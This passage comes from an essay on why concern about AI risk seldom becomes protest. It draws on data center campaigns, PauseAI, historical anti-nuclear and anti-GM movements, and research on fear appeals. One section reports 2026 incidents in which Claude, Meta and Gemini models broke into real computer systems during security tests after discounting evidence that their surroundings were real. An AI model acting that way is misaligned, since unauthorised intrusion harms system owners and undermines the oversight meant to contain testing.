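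The $10,000 median supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. People who object to noise and higher bills can be compensated for them. Someone who thinks AI may kill her children would not normally settle for a tax rebate. But if she reasons that the company will otherwise build the data center somewhere else and the danger will be the same, she might take the money and be just as frightened. Of the non-supporters, 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million, and some said that no amount would be enough.

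### Whether opponents also want to slow AI down

Poll results suggest that people don't oppose data centers only because one might be built nearby. In an Economist/YouGov poll cited by RealClearPolling, 60% of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 24% supported one, while 48% said new data centers were bad for the country and 22% said they were good. But someone can think data centers are bad for the country because of the power grid, without having any view about advanced AI.

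The University of Virginia's survey comes closer because it included a direct question about AI. The researchers had more than 3,200 adults rate how much each of five factors had influenced their judgment of a local data center: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of opponents considered all five, so AI development played some part for most of them. Yet when opponents explained their views in their own words, the words they used most were "water", "resources" and "environment". People seem to accept AI as a reason when it is suggested to them but seldom think of it on their own. About 80% of supporters also considered all five factors, so AI development apparently counted in favor of data centers for some people.

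None of these surveys shows whether people who fight a data center go on to demand anything about AI itself. To find out, researchers would have to follow residents of a town like Granville through a campaign and ask, before and after the vote, whether they wanted safety standards for AI companies and had done anything to get them. If support and action increased more among campaigners than among their neighbors, that would suggest that local campaigns can lead people to act on AI more broadly.

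Some organizers are betting that it is. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on 20 October it held a nationwide walkout to demand a freeze on AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and the environmental group Food & Water Watch among its partners. A sign outside OpenAI's San Francisco office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Humans in Control, another American group, talks about data centers, jobs and child safety as well as the loss of human control. *Announcing Humans in Control* describes a plan for volunteers to question presidential candidates during the primaries, while their positions are still forming.

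PauseAI has mostly kept its distance from the data center campaigns. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, its organizers argue that the group would lose credibility if people took it for part of a general anti-AI movement, some of which they consider inflammatory. A director of its Australian chapter replied that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. When data centers come up, he tries to bring the conversation back to extinction. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that people with other complaints about AI do join the campaign against extinction risk, and that they keep those complaints after joining.

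### The groups that campaign on AI itself

PauseAI began in May 2023. In 2025, it reported having chapters in 13 countries and more than 600 members, and announced a grant to fund four new staff positions. Its growth is best documented in London. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when the chapter's organizer began spending most of his time on the group, about a year before he wrote the piece. In February 2026, the chapter and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does, marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies.

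In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) reports a turnout of around 1,000 at PauseAI's rally on 21 November. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports only hundreds. American protests have been much smaller. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people outside a technology conference in September.

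| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest protest so far | Under 50 | *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 | *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 24 | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, OpenAI's office, San Francisco | About 24 | KQED |
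| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds | Mills |

The walkout took place in 50 American cities and campuses. If turnout at the other sites had been as low as in San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part.

PauseAI UK's organizer estimated in early 2026 that turnout was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 marchers would have become about 730 by late November, so a crowd of 1,000 would be ahead of the trend. But the estimate rests on a few rough counts, and the organizer admits that turnout depends heavily on how much work goes into each event. About half of February's marchers came with Pull the Plug. Even if the trend were real and continued, going from 1,000 marchers to the million the group hopes for would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years.

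Fewer people do the regular work. The organizer counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would turn up fairly reliably when asked. The chapter cost about £100,000 a year to run. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that such groups have received far too little money compared with other AI safety work, so their size partly reflects what donors have chosen to fund.

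For its size, the chapter has been good at reaching politicians. More than 60 signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and the chapter helped organize a parliamentary debate. Only two members of the House of Commons and one lord came to its screening of a documentary in Parliament.

A founder of PauseAI Australia says she found it hard to start, and spent about six hours on her first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, the politician's staff told her that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. She found this hard to believe, given how many people told pollsters they were worried, but now thinks it was plausible because people can be worried without contacting a politician. New volunteers get sample emails and can bring someone experienced to their first meeting.

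PauseAI's organizers also cite a study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more ties to other participants and more organizing experience, rather than stronger convictions. Residents of a town fighting a data center already have such ties through school, church and work. Someone who fears losing control of AI may know no one else who would march about it.

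### How the explanations fare

Powerlessness explains the campaigns best. Very few Americans name AI as the country's biggest issue, but nearly everywhere a local measure gave people an easy way to act on one part of it, they did. The preemptive votes in Ohio are especially useful evidence because those residents could vote but had no project next door. Powerlessness is a worse fit for the residents who got themselves arrested where they presumably had little influence, which looks more like anger than a calculation about winning. Also, no pollster measured whether the voters had felt powerless beforehand.

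The view that there is little failure to explain accounts for the campaigns almost as well. People acted when they had something definite to lose, and most of their reasons would apply equally to an aluminum smelter. On this view, many of the 73% who worry about human survival may also be among the 70% who vote against a data center, without the worry influencing the vote. The view is less able to explain London, where several hundred people or more marched about a danger that most of them could not have seen in their own lives. But they were a tiny part of a city of about nine million, so they are exceptions and do not refute the view.

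Nearness clearly helped the campaigns, as the distance view predicts, because more people oppose a data center in their community than call data centers bad for the country. But while a data center brings noise and water use to its neighbors, they are no closer than anyone else to the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. The campaigns therefore support the distance view less than they seem to, since they show that people act on near harms but not that they would act on AI's larger dangers if those felt near.

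Norgaard's theory of socially organized denial fits the data center campaigns worst on her boldest claim, that communities keep quiet about whatever funds them. Data centers bring tax revenue, yet residents protested loudly about them in public. A defender could reply that the protests were about water, and that residents still didn't mention what the machines inside might become. That may be true, but if both silence and uproar count as denial, no public reaction could count as evidence against the theory.

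The campaigns are too recent to tell us much about fading attention. So far, people have not got used to data centers. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that the share of registered voters who would strongly support one nearby fell from 13% to 4% in a year. Fading attention may still help explain why the local campaigns worked. They had a fixed date to work toward, and a charter amendment stays in force after people lose interest.

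### What a local fight cannot show

Residents of these towns lived near the proposed data centers, had a way to influence the decision, shared a clear grievance and already belonged to a community, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. It would help to compare towns that faced similar proposals but where only some towns let residents force a vote. If people organized equally in both groups, the power to force a vote would matter less than it seems.

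The larger difficulty is that people who fear transformative AI fear the AI itself rather than the data center where it is trained. Neighbors who fought a nuclear plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island were fighting a building that could itself release radiation. A town that keeps out a data center has solved its own problem even if the company builds in the next county and trains the same AI there. Enough refusals might slow the whole industry by making land and power scarce, but the residents of Granville could vote as they did without believing or wanting that.

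They also had to give up very little. A voter could support the charter amendment and keep using chatbots. Slowing AI development might mean waiting longer for a drug her father needs, and we can't tell from her vote whether she would accept that.

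## What earlier movements against risky technologies show

Unlike the data center campaigns, earlier movements did not always have a nearby threat, neighbors to organize with and a vote to win. Most people near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant paid little attention to it until the accident. Campaigners against nuclear weapons drew one of the largest crowds in American history without an accident or a local grievance. Europeans and Americans reacted very differently to the same genetically modified crops.

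### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Catastrophe and Control* (Roush, 1994) cites later estimates of less than one extra cancer death in the region. But residents couldn't know that at the time. For days, experts contradicted each other about how much radiation was escaping and whether a bubble of hydrogen might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 200,000 people fled.

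Before the accident, a small group called Three Mile Island Alert had been working from a basement apartment in Harrisburg to warn people about the plant. Afterward, thousands of people joined it or one of four other major groups that soon formed nearby.

The sociologist Edward Walsh studied these groups in 1981 and attributed their rise to *suddenly imposed grievances*, which an event abruptly forces on people. Many of his colleagues thought grievances explained little about protest, because "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement that has money and organizers. That view could not easily explain the rise in protest around Harrisburg, where the main change was the grievance. But Walsh did not think an accident was enough. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes his view that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available",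 as it was from the national anti-nuclear movement.

Researchers who surveyed the area found that people's experiences during the accident explained their later attitudes better than their earlier politics did. Residents had learned that a meltdown could happen and that the people in charge were confused. In 1980, fewer than 8% of those living within 25 miles thought the plant's operator was believable or reliable.

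*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared activists from four of the protest groups and found that residents had become activists in different ways. In two larger communities, many had protested before and recruited through friends. In the other two, recruitment relied less on existing networks and people formed alliances around their shared grievance, so a bad enough shock can apparently make up for some lack of organization.

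The plant's other reactor was undamaged, and the groups campaigned to keep it shut. About 70% of residents agreed with them. In a nonbinding referendum in May 1982, voters in three nearby counties opposed a restart by two to one. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the restart in 1985, and the reactor was running again that October. Residents had won a six-year delay, but Roush attributes much of it to the company's own troubles, including operators who cheated on exams and thousands of faulty steam tubes.

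Even here, most worried people did little. About 600,000 people lived within 25 miles. If 70% of them, counting children, were opponents, that would be 420,000 people. Roush writes of "hundreds" of committed activists, and even 1,000 would be only one in 420 opponents.

The accident also changed opinion nationally. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a student fellowship, reports that support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%. These figures are best taken as approximate, because the essay also reports that over 20% of people had no opinion before the accident, which would bring the total above 100%.

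The harm done by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't explain such a strong reaction, since earlier American nuclear accidents, some of them deadly, had received much less attention. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. There was also little other news that week, and the accident took up 40% of the evening television news.

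The accident was only one reason nuclear power stopped growing. Utilities had started canceling plants years earlier, and construction costs were rising sharply. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that the American movement grew out of the industry's early decline. When the industry got into financial trouble in the 1970s, its supporters defended it politically, which gave opponents a visible target.

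### Chernobyl and other dangers without a movement

Western Europe's uneven response to the explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 suggests that sudden grievances are not enough to produce protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) tested this in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* by counting protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in West Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in participation, and the Netherlands had no increase, with only a few dozen people at its rallies.

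In 1987, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by 27 percentage points in the Netherlands, compared with 19 in West Germany. West Germany received more radiation on average in the year after the Chernobyl accident, but in the first weeks nobody could tell which areas would be worst affected. Mass demonstrations also took place at Brokdorf, in a part of northern Germany that received little fallout.

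Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to political circumstances. West Germans were already fighting a planned nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident, and the main opposition party supported them. Dutch activists had been largely inactive since a failed campaign in 1981. They might have rallied against two proposed power stations, but the government faced an election and quickly postponed the decision. This gave opponents some of what they wanted and removed the immediate reason to protest.

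The same study compared opinion in eight countries with how much of their planned nuclear capacity they had built. In the table, a positive number means that opponents outnumbered supporters. The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Share of 1974 plan built by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 points | 6 points | 132% |
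| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |

Of the eight countries Koopmans and Duyvendak compared, opposition to nuclear power shrank only in France and Belgium, which built all the plants they had planned and more. They conclude that where people could not stop nuclear power, they stopped seeing it as a problem. If they are right, people who see no way to stop AI may eventually stop minding it. But eight countries are a small sample, and in Italy public opinion may have changed first, since the plants closed after Chernobyl had frightened the public.

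Studies of protest usually start with a protest, so they can easily overlook places where people faced a similar danger and did nothing. Rachel Wright and Hilary Boudet avoided this in *To Act or Not to Act* by choosing 20 American communities that faced proposals for large energy projects. Movements emerged in only 10. No single factor separated the communities that mobilized from those that didn't, and in *What Makes People Mobilize*, Boudet told Stanford Social Innovation Review not to expect a simple explanation.

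### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is the strongest evidence against the claim that people won't act on remote dangers. No American town had experienced nuclear war, and the threat was not specific to any neighborhood. Small groups had protested against nuclear weapons for decades (Politics Outdoors, *Froze and Reversed the Arms Race, June 12 anniversary*, 2022), and in the early 1980s millions of people joined them.

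Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* traces the campaign to Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher. American peace groups were already asking the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In December 1979, Forsberg urged them to call for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, and predicted that most Americans would then agree. The change answered the objection that the Soviets would get ahead. It also gave the groups a demand they could put on a ballot. New Jersey's 1982 ballot question, reproduced in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, asked voters whether they supported a "mutual" freeze, and every county voted yes.

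The campaign grew through local votes:

- In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze.
- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did the same.
- That fall, the freeze won in nine of ten states and in all but three of the cities and counties that voted on it.

About a third of the American electorate lived in places that voted on the freeze that fall. *Framing matters* (Waging Nonviolence, 2012) reports this as a third of the electorate taking part, which could be right only if everyone eligible voted.

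These results are as lopsided as the data center votes of 2026, even though a freeze would not have spared voters any local nuisance such as truck traffic. People will evidently vote against a distant danger if someone puts it on the ballot and voting on it takes no extra effort.

Marching takes more effort, but nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, according to Wittner. *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, puts the crowd at around three-quarters of a million. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures.

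The campaign could reach so many people because activists took freeze resolutions to organizations they already belonged to, instead of recruiting people one at a time. The Catholic Church, most large Protestant denominations and 25 national labor unions endorsed the freeze. Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th Anniversary June 12 Peace Rally* names organizers from Riverside Church in New York, the disarmament group SANE and the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee. The movement also overlapped with the fight over nuclear power. In February 1983, the calendar of Three Mile Island Alert (1983) listed a week of freeze films and slide shows, and the group's planning council met at the Quaker meeting house in Harrisburg. A churchgoer who would never have looked for a protest group could hear about the freeze at church from someone she had known for years.

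A defender of the distance view could reply that nuclear war did not feel remote in 1982. Missiles could arrive within an hour, people knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what the bombs did, and members of President Reagan's administration had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. That talk probably made war seem more likely. But the missiles had been there for decades without drawing crowds of this size, so nearness can't fully explain them.

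The freeze movement shrank quickly. *Remembering June 12*, in The Nation, describes the New York rally as its peak. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Media coverage fell after that year, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had put the freeze in its platform. Yet public support was steady when the decline began, averaging 72% across five polls in 1983, almost the same as in 1982. As with worry about climate change during the pandemic, support for the freeze held up while attention to it fell.

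The two governments never negotiated the freeze, but Wittner credits the movement with changing Reagan's policy. In March 1982, two senators announced a freeze resolution, and in April Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The timing is fairly good evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said. It is harder to credit the campaign with the arms treaties of the late 1980s, because they also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Gorbachev said that the peace movement had influenced him, but he also had economic reasons to spend less on weapons.

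### Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, for example to help them survive a weedkiller. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and shipments reached Europe the same year. The timing was terrible for the industry, because the British public had just learned that official assurances about food could be wrong. The government had said for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 it admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease".

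Between 1998 and 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops. In the United States, GM ingredients spread through processed food with little resistance, and Congress did not require labels until 2016. Schurman and Munro report in *Fighting for the Future of Food* that in the late 1990s some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture, narrowed their work to a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions.

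Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, attributes much of the European movement's success to the structure of the food industry. Sentience Institute's case study of GM food similarly finds that advocacy affects a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power than sellers. A supermarket may lose customers to competitors if it keeps GM soy, and dropping it raises ingredient costs only slightly. Once the big chains refuse GM ingredients, farmers have little reason to buy the seed, even if it is legal. American shoppers were less able to apply this pressure because, without labels, they couldn't tell which products to avoid.

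Protest also affected decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that opposition to biotechnology weakened the technology's supporters within the firms and divided the firms' leaders. Some companies shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany, but others did not, depending on how they made decisions.

Other researchers put more weight on culture, such as Europeans' attachment to traditional food and farming. There are only two regions to compare, and they differed in their shops, regulators, food scares and values, so nobody can say how much each contributed. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* described the circumstances as peculiar and the victory as rare, and predicted that the victory would become harder to sustain as world markets changed.

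The case also shows why mobilization should not be treated as a sign of good judgment. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. On that evidence, the Americans who ignored the issue were not overlooking a health danger.

### What AI has and lacks at the end of 2026

Some of the same conditions recur in the successful campaigns, though none of the campaigns had all of them in full.

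| Condition | Earlier movements | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that people could influence | The reactor restart, freeze referendums, supermarkets' choice of ingredients | Local votes on data centers, but no comparable vote on AI development |
| A simple demand | "No restart", a mutual freeze, no GM ingredients | Pauses, freezes, safety standards and data center limits |
| Organizations that already existed | Churches, unions, peace and environmental groups | Some unions and climate groups |
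| Powerful allies | The German Social Democrats, the US Democrats in 1984, European supermarkets | Some politicians, and AI executives who want a slower pace |
| Distrust of those in charge | Strong after Three Mile Island and mad cow disease | Strong toward both AI companies and government |

AI campaigners have plenty of public sympathy and distrust to work with, but they are weakest on having a clear demand and a binding decision to campaign over. The nuclear freeze movement held symbolic votes when it had no binding decision to influence, so AI campaigners can partly make up for not having one. A clear demand is harder to come up with. A freeze on warheads was easy to explain because warheads can be counted, but people would have to argue over which AI systems a freeze covered. A freeze on American companies alone would also invite the objection that Forsberg's change was meant to answer,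 with China in place of the Soviet Union.

A freeze may also go further than most Americans want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. About 72% of the public supported the nuclear freeze before Congress voted on it, while only 30% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll chose stopping AI development over slowing it down or carrying on.

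### The AI security incidents of summer 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model, and The Indian Express reported others by Google's Gemini.

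Software had entered places without permission, and several leading companies had the same problem within months. If any event was going to affect AI the way Three Mile Island affected nuclear power, this seemed a plausible candidate.

The incidents' effect on public opinion is unclear. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% of Americans viewed AI negatively, with hacking among the risks they cited. But hacking could mean criminals using AI as well as AI acting on its own. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of respondents to AP-NORC's September poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but those respondents may have been thinking about jobs or about Trump. To isolate the incidents' effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after them, and ask whether people had heard of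 them. Pew last asked its question about concern and excitement in June, so asking it again would provide the before-and-after comparison.

The AI incidents did not set off mass protest. The largest AI protest in the autumn of 2026 drew at most about 1,000 people, whereas about 150,000 rallied against nuclear power in Washington less than six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident.

One difference is that hardly anyone outside the affected organizations had to change their plans for the day because of the AI incidents in 2026. In Pennsylvania, parents took their children out of school and drove away without knowing when they could return. The confusion at Three Mile Island also went on for days on live television, while the AI companies mostly described events that were already over, and their disclosures had to compete for attention with a war and a midterm campaign.

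The lack of a movement to take up the issue probably mattered at least as much. Only several hundred people in the much larger Washington crowd came from around the plant. Most of the rest were responding to an accident somewhere else, as Americans could have done in 2026, but they had an established national movement to call them to protest. AI protest groups were much smaller and had no license hearing or restart vote to direct people's anger at. In that respect, the United States in September 2026 resembled the Netherlands after Chernobyl, where many people opposed nuclear power but hardly anyone marched.

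AI incidents could still trigger a movement. Americans paid little attention to several nuclear accidents before 1979, and the break-ins of 2026 may turn out to be more like those. An incident that shut down a region's hospitals for a week while Congress was debating safety rules would be a much better test.

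## How to communicate the risk

Nobody who worries about AI should hope for an incident like that, and campaigners who don't want to wait for one have to rely on words. So far they have mostly issued warnings, and whether a warning moves people to act depends partly on what other information it includes.

### Fear, and something to do about it

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* in the 1990s to describe how people respond to frightening messages. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, people judge the threat (how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them) and the *efficacy* of the recommended response (whether it would work and whether they could carry it out). People who see little threat ignore the message. Those who see a serious threat and a workable response try to control the danger.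 Those who see a serious threat but no workable response control their fear instead, by resisting the message, as *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists defensive reactions that psychologists had identified by 1953, including playing down the danger and turning on the person who gave the warning.

A mother who hears that measles is spreading at her son's school can take him to a clinic. If she watches a video about AI killing everyone, she has no similar step to take, so she may close the video and decide the speaker is a crank. The model links two of the explanations for inaction on AI, since it predicts that people will avoid the subject *because* they feel powerless.

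*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people, mostly from studies of health messages. People who saw a frightening message moved toward the recommended attitude, intention or behavior by 0.29 standard deviations more than people who saw a milder message or none. The average person who saw the frightening message would therefore be closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

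The effect of frightening messages was 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. This supports half of the model, since efficacy statements went with a larger effect. But frightening messages without them still worked a little, and the researchers found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. Some people surely get defensive, but apparently not enough to cancel out the effect on everyone else.

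The 0.43 and 0.21 figures come mostly from different studies, which could differ in ways other than efficacy. Some experiments varied efficacy directly, with mixed results. In one of the larger ones, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller one, by Ordoñana and colleagues, efficacy made almost no difference.

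In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. Most Americans are already concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so campaigners would probably gain more by telling people what they can do than by scaring them further.

Fear appeals may do little to make people act. Researchers still dispute whether they work at all, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who think they work only in very rare cases. Behavior is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and the only study that measured behavior found that adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

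Health messages also have an advantage over political ones, because a vaccine works whether or not anyone else gets one, while a letter to a senator may do nothing. A campaign has to find an action that might really work, such as calling an undecided legislator before a close vote, rather than just assert that an action is effective.

### The best message depends on the goal

Campaigners also need to decide what they want a message to achieve. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises that experts had proposed to motivate climate action. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a literary passage.

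Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

| Outcome | Average level | What worked best | Change from control group |
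|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | 85.7 | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | 72.2 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | 56.9% | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | +12.1 points |
| Pages of the tree-planting task (0–8) | 5.2 | Nothing beat the control group | None, or a decrease |

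The interventions that most increased belief, policy support and sharing all reduced tree planting. The gloomy message, which people shared most, also lowered support for climate policies among people who had doubts about climate change. A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would choose the gloomy one, and might end up with a large audience that did less.

Participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. The tree task came last, and the messages that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other messages seemed to increase tree planting, though this analysis was exploratory. Even so, a campaign also has to compete for people's time.

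In a linked study, neither behavioral scientists nor the general public could accurately predict how the messages would affect tree planting in the United States. Correcting people's misperceptions of what others think had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, though it looks promising in theory. In a later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method that major environmental agencies promote, did not change their behavior, while other strategies were more effective.

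### What researchers have tested on AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of messages about AI. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Its four authors accept that AI could cause human extinction and want a public movement to demand safeguards. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make AI risk a bigger public issue, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank.

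One survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth.

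The survey measured which messages people found compelling, not what they did afterward. Because respondents had to choose, some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made them want to call Congress. The focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning theme leads to political action. People cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In the petition experiment, a speech predicting job losses did not clearly make people more willing to sign.

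Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the score for mental health, and better writing might similarly have raised the score for existential risk. The Seismic Foundation also favored jobs and children before this test began, having settled on them as its best themes after a survey in June.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people reject talk of extinction partly because reminders of death make them defensive. They admit that nobody has tested this for AI. In health research, Tannenbaum and colleagues drew three predictions about mentioning death from the same theory and tested them, and none held up. A simpler explanation seems to be that people can picture losing a job but have trouble picturing the end of the world.

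Another objection is that talking about existential risk distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none.

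In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Readers in the second experiment thought these harms would matter somewhat less (by 0.42 on a ten-point scale), but the larger third experiment did not replicate this. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

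Hoes and Gilardi showed that a reader can worry about extinction and biased software at once. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking this result as showing that the distraction claim is false. A Senate committee with time for one hearing still has to choose a subject, and the experiments can't show whether warnings about extinction take up time that legislators and reporters would otherwise spend on biased software.

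A longer presentation may change people's views more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at Harvard on 11 March, taken before and after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and questions from the audience. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the paper and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

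The jump in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and 61% chose the same one both times. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before moved most; nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction, and there was no control group. They were also told in the question to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The event shows that a sympathetic audience can become somewhat more worried in an hour, but nobody measured whether any of them then acted on that worry.

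### Whether to start with jobs and children

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to start with that risk or with nearer harms. The best argument for starting with nearer harms is that people have to care about AI before they will support rules for it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. Earlier open letters and summits about catastrophic risk had no such effect.

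On this view, concern about one harm can also lead to rules that cover others. If parents' anger leads to a law requiring independent tests before a company releases a chatbot, the inspectors who check whether it encourages self-harm could later check whether it helps people build weapons or tries to escape control. Environmental policy grew in a similar way, as campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together under one name.

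The best argument for starting with extinction risk is that campaigns tend to get what they ask for. A legislature can respond to angry parents by setting an age limit, and a company can comply while still building the system the campaigners feared. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that mobilization might stall at such fixes. The parents would then be satisfied, and the campaigners would have to start again with a public that thought Congress had dealt with AI. People who join because they fear extinction will know that an age limit doesn't prevent it.

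The subject of extinction can also draw an audience, although it did poorly in the survey. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns on existential risk, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. That shows the value of a popular presenter more than the appeal of the subject, but it does mean that a message about extinction can reach people who don't already care.

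Some people who oppose the extinction message may object more to the priority it gives AI than to what it says about the risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of respondents who rejected a statement calling preventing extinction from AI a global priority. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more. A message that didn't ask them to rank AI against problems like climate change might persuade them more easily.

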